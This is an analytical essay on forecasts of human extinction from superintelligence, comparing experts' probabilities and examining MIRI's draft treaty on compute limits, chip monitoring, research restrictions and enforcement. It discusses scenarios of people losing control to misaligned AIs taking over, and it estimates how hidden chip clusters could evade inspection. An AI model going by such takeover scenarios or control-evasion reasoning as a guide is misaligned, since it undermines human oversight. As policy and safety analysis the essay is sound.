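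This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on data about one company and Lifland and colleagues say that METR's report influenced them more than anything else. They published quickly and warn that there may be errors. Even under their most aggressive earlier forecast, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November was less than 4%, and they haven't determined why that forecast was wrong.

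Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts have moved in both directions. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

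A revision of a year or two makes little difference to Soares's ten-year forecast. If the superhuman researcher took four times as long as the group now expects, it would still arrive by about 2031. Somebody who accepts the group's reasoning could reasonably put P(feasible in time) at 0.9 or higher. But the group assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, so its dates can't be used to estimate P(not halted).

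Others have recently moved in the same direction. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, writes that earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He was impressed by how fast AI had improved in fields where a computer can check the answers, and thinks AI research may be similar.

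Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, isn't convinced. In his debate with Kokotajlo, which Patel hosted, he said they differ mainly over a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AIs find ever better ways of using a fixed supply of chips and data, and each improvement makes the next one easier, so ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%.

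Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If that is also his median for superintelligence, his P(feasible in time) is below one half, and Soares's forecast fails on that estimate even if a superintelligence would certainly kill everyone and nobody would ever halt its development. For example, if P(feasible in time) is 0.4 and the other probabilities are each 1, their product is 0.4. But Erdil could expect superintelligence somewhat earlier than 2040, because full automation could include physical work that a superintelligence in Soares's sense wouldn't need to do at first.

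Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, sees AI as a "normal technology" whose effects depend on how quickly people adapt to it. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts that this view could stop being correct if there were a break with the past, for example through AI that repeatedly improves itself. He said this in July, before METR began its study. People with very different expectations therefore agree on the need to watch whether AI's contribution to AI research keeps growing.

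### Other people's probabilities

Kokotajlo expects superintelligence sooner than almost anyone else, but he is less ready than Soares to predict extinction. When Patel introduced him as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years, Kokotajlo corrected him. He said people will probably lose control to misaligned AIs in a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially, but he doesn't think it likely that everyone will be dead by then.

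Most well-known estimates differ from Soares's in the event or the period they cover, and often in both. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026) reports Evan Hubinger's figure, which covers nearly the same event and period as Soares's. In a BBC radio interview in December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton also gave an estimate for extinction, 10% to 20%, but over the next three decades. Spread evenly, that would be only 3% to 7% in ten years. He may have become more worried since then. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026) reports that he called Hubinger's figure for a single decade "not unreasonable" on the BBC program *Newsnight* in September 2026.

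The large surveys of AI researchers predate the advances of 2026. The group AI Impacts repeated its 2022 survey in 2023 with more than 2,700 researchers, and the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster was again 5%.

Trained forecasters have generally been less worried. In one project, eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned experts spent eight weeks discussing why they disagreed about the risk. At the end, the median skeptic gave an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 a 0.12% chance, and the median concerned expert gave it 20%.

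| Whose estimate | Probability | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | more than 50% | extinction | ten years |
| Hubinger | more than 10% | extinction | ten years |
| Hinton | 10% to 20% | extinction | thirty years |
| Carlsmith, revised | more than 10% | extinction or permanent loss of control | by 2070 |
| AI researchers, median | 5% | extinction or something comparably bad | no deadline |
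| Concerned experts, median | 20% | existential catastrophe | by 2100 |
| Skeptical forecasters, median | 0.12% | existential catastrophe | by 2100 |

Hubinger probably disagrees with Soares mainly about P(extinction if built), because he thinks well of existing models' values. If he accepted the illustrative 0.8 and 0.75 for the other two probabilities, his minimum of 10% would mean at least a 17% chance of extinction if somebody built a superintelligence.

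Hinton and Soares disagree more than their percentages suggest, because Hinton's estimate covers thirty years and Soares's covers ten. Companies are more likely to build a superintelligence in the longer period, so Hinton's total of 10% to 20% implies only a modest probability of extinction if one is built, unless he thinks a halt is likely.

For the skeptical forecasters, timing was much more important. When the organizers asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, the median concerned expert said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. Someone who expects it in 2450 can give a tiny probability for this century without a view on whether a superintelligence would be friendly. The events of 2026 count against this kind of skepticism in particular.

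Jacob Coxon said in a television interview that humanity might not be here in five years, a shorter deadline than Soares's. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, rejects that claim in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He thinks AI is already doing harm and that end-of-the-world fantasies distract people from that harm. But a forecast that people will survive until 2030 is compatible with Soares's, because most of the danger Soares sees could come between 2030 and 2036.

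None of this amounts to a consensus which Soares has misread. Lawfare's review of the book considers three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI. People with the same evidence answer them very differently. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a similar stalemate over AI's economic effects, with the two groups staying far apart even when they had an incentive to find common ground. Its author, a skeptic, suspects that they disagree less about AI than about the beliefs they started with.

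### Do the numbers mean anything?

Some critics therefore object to giving probabilities at all. Ball, a science writer, thinks the problem is how people have framed the debate, not which figure is right. He thinks the AI industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose creations ordinary people can't understand, and that journalists take these men's fears seriously because they believe the myth. He complains that hardly anyone asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from.

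The question is reasonable to ask about an AI company employee's guess, but it applies less to Soares, who doesn't work for an AI company and wants governments to stop what those companies are doing. Even if the industry profits from frightening people, that wouldn't show whether its models are dangerous.

Adam Becker's complaint that the book makes no evidence-based scientific case is more relevant to the number. In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explained why probabilities of extinction from AI are unreliable. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes. Astronomers have few large asteroid impacts to count, but they understand how asteroids move. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no past cases and no established theory, so they rely on judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor thought governments shouldn't base policy on such numbers.

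A good record on other questions wouldn't settle the matter, since someone can forecast elections well and have no skill at forecasting something that has never happened. Soares's forecast is also hard to check afterwards. If it comes true, nobody will be left to check it, and if people are still here in October 2036, that will be only modest evidence against it. Suppose you trust two forecasters equally, and one gives extinction a 55% chance while the other gives it 5%. They gave survival chances of 45% and 95%, so after surviving you should still give the pessimist about a 32% chance of having been right. If governments halt AI development in the meantime, survival will be even weaker evidence.

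The parts of the forecast are easier to test than the total. By the end of 2027 it should be fairly clear whether AI has replaced human researchers at the leading companies. If it hasn't, the case for a high P(feasible in time) will be weaker, and the forecasters who expected it will have to explain why it hasn't happened. Lifland and Kokotajlo have already graded their own earlier predictions. P(extinction if built) has no similar test until somebody builds a superintelligence.

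The usual reply to critics of these numbers is that people have to decide what to do anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* that people must be able to act while they are uncertain, "or we won't act at all". A government that lets companies continue is acting as though the risk were acceptable, even if no official has written down a percentage. A low number also needs support. One reader of Carlsmith's draft pointed out that his 5% meant he was 95% confident that no such disaster would happen by 2070.

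Their reply supports a rough estimate but not a precise one. If a government thought that a costly precaution was worthwhile whenever the risk of extinction was above 1%, it would take the precaution at 10% or 57% but not at 0.12%. For this government, the important disagreement is between the skeptical forecasters and people like Hubinger, and it could act without deciding whether Soares is right that the risk is above one half.

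## The call to halt general-purpose AI development

As a precaution, Soares wants government to halt the training of general-purpose AI, and he wants development to turn to narrower uses such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars. According to Tech Times UK, he told Thompson that the answer is "to not build the thing that would kill everybody".

He thinks nations should treat a rogue superintelligence as "at least on par with nuclear weapons". In Gioino's account of the interview, he called it "frankly more dangerous", because a nuclear weapon can level a city but not a planet, and can't escape or make itself more explosive. He then cited American strikes on Iran's uranium enrichment sites, which targeted a step toward building a weapon. "I can imagine being in favor of air strikes on Canadian data centers," he said, if Canadians were trying to build a superintelligence and had a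 real chance of succeeding. He didn't call for strikes on any existing data center. Canada is a close US ally, so the example suggests that he would apply the same rule to friendly countries.

When Thompson asked what he would fund with an unlimited budget, Soares said he would "buy the chip supply chain" and then refuse to sell anyone more chips.

MIRI has a much more detailed proposal. In MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that members of Congress had asked them what legislation would help. They say they aren't policy experts and refer readers to MIRI's technical governance team. In November 2025, after comments from Soares and others, that team published a full draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

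### Why one country can't stop alone

If the book's thesis is right, no country gains by winning the race to superintelligence, and a halt that leaves out one capable country only changes who causes the disaster. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't make anyone else stop, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. These estimates, from 2025, are for matching the leading models of the day, not for reaching superintelligence.

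If superintelligence endangers everyone, governments have a reason to stop developing it together but little reason to stop alone. Suppose two governments each believe that a superintelligence has a 30% chance of killing everyone and a 70% chance of making its owner the dominant power. If only one stops, the other still builds it, so the 30% risk remains and the country that stopped has given up its chance of dominance. If both stop, neither faces the risk.

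Dario Amodei's position follows the same logic. According to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), he thinks the United States should pause only if China does too. He rates the chances of that as "very low", but adds that "we should try". Unlike the two governments in the example, a government that fully accepted the book's thesis would have no reason to build a superintelligence, whatever its rivals did, and a strong reason to prevent them from building one.

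A halt would lower P(not halted), the middle factor in the forecast. If that factor fell from the illustrative 0.75 to 0.25, the chance of extinction within ten years would fall from 57% to 19%. Soares can therefore forecast a high chance of extinction and still call it avoidable. But a halt wouldn't by itself make a superintelligence safer, so it would have to last until somebody knew how to build one safely.

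### Limits on training

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They limit computation instead. Their unit is the floating-point operation, a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication, and they measure sets of chips by comparison with the H100, an Nvidia chip that AI companies use widely. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps the figures from the November draft:

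| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, and only methods on an approved list |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden, apart from special exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
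| Operating a cluster of chips equal to more than 16 H100s | Only in a monitored facility |

These limits are far below current practice. Meta used about 38 times the maximum to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 Claude models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, or 100 times the maximum (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). Under the agreement, companies would therefore have to make their new models much smaller, not just freeze training at its present scale.

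Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI. Their precedent for a limit below what countries already have is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and other naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

Companies could go on running the models they had already trained. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded the limit, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. Governments couldn't get the downloaded copies back, but they could prevent large amounts of further training.

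This permission looks riskier now than it did in 2025. Scher and colleagues wrote then that existing AIs didn't obviously seem capable of contributing much to creating a superintelligence. METR has since found signs that AI is substantially speeding up research at Anthropic. Scher and colleagues accept that once AIs can automate much of AI development, governments will have to control how people use them as well as how companies train them, which would be more invasive. By that reasoning, the draft may already need stricter rules.

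### Where narrow AI ends

Soares's distinction between general-purpose and narrow AI is easy to apply to a chatbot or a program that predicts protein structures, but harder to apply to a system that reads medical papers, suggests new drugs, plans experiments and writes the software to analyze the results. Such a system might work only on cancer, but it would need many of the skills that make a general-purpose model useful and dangerous. In his August 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is difficult to tell benign AI from dangerous AI. He and his colleagues also concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, and that they should refine it to clearly exclude harmless programs such as spellcheckers.

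Counting operations avoids much of this problem. Below 10²² operations, anyone could train any kind of model, and nobody would have to decide whether it was narrow. The distinction would matter mainly for projects that needed an exception to the upper limit. A new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, could grant exceptions for things like self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and the United States and China could each veto any exception.

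A company that wanted a general-purpose model would then have a reason to present it as a medical one. Officials would examine the code and data before monitored training began, and could stop training if the model showed worrying abilities. They could easily tell a model trained on protein structures from one trained on most of the internet. The cancer system would be harder to judge, and officials would have to either reject a useful research tool or permit something close to what the agreement is meant to prevent.

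### Limits on research

A fixed limit on computation becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a company could stay within a limit of 10²⁴ operations and match a model that now needs 10²⁶. A single idea can also reduce the requirement suddenly. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reduced it by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

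The same trend would undermine chip monitoring. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could operate unmonitored, need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. After five years of improvement at the usual rate, they could achieve in about three days what now takes two years. Governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller sets of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues are certain that this would be undesirable, and they doubt that it is even possible.

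They propose that countries prohibit or closely monitor research on much better ways of training general-purpose models, on training methods that spread the work over many small sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Countries would also ban funding, publishing or teaching any research they prohibit. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, could continue.

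Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. One precedent they cite is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen came up with it. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

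Officials would check that countries were keeping to the research limits by interviewing researchers, tracking their job changes, and placing auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because so few people are involved. From the lists of contributors to major models, they estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They also propose incentives like those offered after the Cold War, when an international center gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills to other countries.

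This is probably the weakest part of the plan. A large research project would need many people and chips, but a few people with ordinary computers could look for an entirely different way of building AI. Scher and colleagues agree that such a group would be much harder to detect. AI agents can now do some of the research too, and have already trained known faults out of other models. Tracking a few thousand human experts therefore gives less assurance.

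### Finding and watching the chips

Chips are easier to monitor than ideas because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Soares's imaginary purchase would use the same bottlenecks to cut off the supply, whereas Scher and colleagues would let production continue under supervision.

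Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s and move it to a facility that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Countries would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center.

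Inside the facility, the inspectors would have to distinguish training a model from running one. Chips that are training a model together exchange far more data than chips that are answering users' questions. Inspectors could require slower connections between the chips, which would leave existing services working but make large-scale training impractical. They could also install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun some of the operator's declared work to check that the results match. Chips that securely report their own activity could replace some inspections, but Scher and colleagues expect it would take two to five years to develop ones that a government couldn't secretly defeat.

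To cheat, a government would have to keep chips outside these facilities. The table shows the draft's judgments about how easily others would find those chips, and how much time a hidden cluster would need at the speed per chip that Scher and colleagues assume.

| Hidden cluster | Chance of discovery | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | Possibly low | 4 months | 32 years |
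| 1,000 H100s | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 H100s | Probably high | 1 day | 4 months |
| 100,000 H100s | Very high | 3 hours | 12 days |

A determined government could therefore secretly break the 10²⁴ limit. It would need either several years to perform 10²⁶ operations or a cluster that foreign intelligence services could probably find. This is good protection if dangerous models need that much computation, but it depends on the research limits working.

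Governments already have trouble tracking chips. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in December 2026 at which members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about the alleged diversion of his company's chips to China through a firm called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it. A treaty would give investigators better records and Chinese cooperation, but it would also have to account for chips already hidden.

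Countries could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the request being approved. However, an Executive Council would have to approve the request by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Each of the two countries that matter most could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues propose to partly make up for this with both countries' own satellites and spies, and with asylum for whistleblowers. A veto would also look suspicious, though a country might only be protecting military secrets.

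The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea acquired them after leaving. The world has survived these exceptions, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it wouldn't survive a single exception to an agreement on superintelligence.

### Force and power

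If a country kept trying to build a superintelligence, the others would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could take what Scher and colleagues call "Protective Actions": sabotaging its computers, seizing its chips or bombing its data centers. A country doing this would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would end the attack, and it couldn't use the attack to seize territory or change a government. The same rules would apply to countries outside the agreement. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters.

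These provisions could lead to a war. The parties would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but a country outside the agreement would not. Scher and colleagues cite the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, the air strikes on its nuclear sites in 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither country had nuclear weapons. An attack on a data center in China, Russia or the United States, which do have them, would be far more dangerous.

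An attacker could also be mistaken. Under the draft, a country needs "credible evidence" before it acts, but it can judge the evidence for itself, and the Executive Council reviews the attack only afterwards. Scher and colleagues answer that governments that understood the danger would use force even without a treaty, so it is better to agree on limits in advance. They also think a clear threat would make force less likely to be needed. That is plausible if every major government believes a superintelligence would kill everyone. But a government that expected to control its superintelligence might see the threat as an attempt to keep its country weak, and hide its project more carefully.

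The draft leaves little time for diplomacy if a country openly breaks the agreement, because that country would already have chips and could start training at once. If governments destroyed their AI chips and closed the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI in the meantime. Scher and colleagues chose not to have the chips destroyed. They mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, but don't include the switches in the draft.

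Another worry is that governments could abuse their new powers. They would know where the large clusters were, inspect companies' training data, and keep records on researchers. Two governments could also veto much of the world's AI development. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence could give between one and ten people unrivaled power. This reply is useful against somebody who expects alignment to succeed, but those who accept the book's thesis have to compare the risk of oppression with the risk of extinction.

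### What a halt would cost

The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it only after alignment researchers have built a record of success over many years and experts agree that the researchers' methods would work on a superintelligence. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially but might also be too short. They acknowledge that their plan would give up some benefits of AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and end the United States' technological lead.

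Whether a halt is worth the medical advances it would delay depends on how much it reduces the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that more advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that narrow AI and existing models would prevent none of them. A 20-year halt would then result in 120 million additional deaths, equal to about 1.5% of the people now alive. If saving lives were the only consideration, the halt would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, that threshold would rise to about 7 points.

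On these assumptions, Soares's estimate easily justifies a halt, but the skeptical forecasters' estimate of 0.12% doesn't. Hubinger's minimum of 10% is enough in both cases, but only if the halt removes most of the danger. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for a halt, as would counting what narrow AI could do for medicine in the meantime. But a halt also has to make the eventual superintelligence safer. If researchers understood alignment no better after 20 years, the halt would have delayed the benefits of general-purpose AI without reducing the risk.

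### Slowing down instead

Some people who take the danger seriously would rather slow AI development than stop it. Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown at a conference in San Francisco in September 2026, according to a Guardian report in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Jensen Huang argued against a slowdown and advised developers to "run as fast as you can". Jaan Tallinn, who has invested in Anthropic, is closer to Soares's position. Dina reports that Tallinn told the BBC that AI training "needs to stop".

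The case for slowing down rather than halting is that researchers may learn most about aligning an AI by working with one that is only slightly weaker. A ban above 10²⁴ operations would deny them such new models. Someone who shares MacAskill's estimate of a 1% to 10% risk of takeover could reasonably prefer to keep building more capable models, with time to study each one and the option to stop if the results were bad. This would also delay the benefits of AI less than a halt would.

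Yudkowsky and Soares think that what developers learn from weaker AIs won't prepare them for the first AI able to take over. If they're right, slowing development would delay the disaster without making it much less likely. Whether to slow down or stop therefore depends more on how much people can learn from weaker AIs than on the exact probability of extinction.

Scher and colleagues give practical reasons for not waiting. Nobody knows how to recognize the last safe model in advance. Meanwhile, chips spread to more places, governments may build secret data centers, and better algorithms make smaller clusters more dangerous. A slowdown also requires many of the same verification measures as a halt, since a country can't confirm that its rival has slowed down without knowing how the rival is using its chips.

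The two groups could work together on the early steps of the gradual approach that MIRI outlines, even if Amodei and Soares still disagree about where the limits on training should be. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips within their own borders. They would then set up secure lines between senior officials and warn each other before large training runs. They would wait until later to negotiate limits on training and test ways of verifying them.

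### Policy in December 2026

The American proposal closest to Soares's demand is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the present course.

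When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill in September, Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled Congress and President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Democrats will take control of Congress in January, but Trump could still veto the bill. It would also apply only to the United States. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company might catch up about six months into a US pause, unless China paused as well.

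Three other proposals have more detailed plans for regulating advanced models. Hashim and colleagues compare them:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give the government power to block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before the companies use them internally.

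The SAFE AI Act comes closest to limiting development itself. A federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into developing their models, such as computing power. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim thinks would effectively let it ban fully automated AI research. In principle, the agency could set the permitted growth very low, but it wouldn't have to, and it would have no authority over companies in other countries.

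Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, the limits on growth could begin in July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, so the agency might start to control automated research only after companies had automated it.

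Public opinion may be moving faster than Congress. A poll for Transformer, the publication Hashim and colleagues write for, found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. MIRI expects that a crisis or a surge of public support could suddenly make a treaty possible, as has happened with other policies. But voters who support a slowdown may not support ending general-purpose training, and none of these bills would end it worldwide.

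Diplomacy is at an earlier stage. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". Scher and colleagues put such channels in the second of their six stages, and a ban on training above 10²⁴ operations enters the negotiations only in the third.
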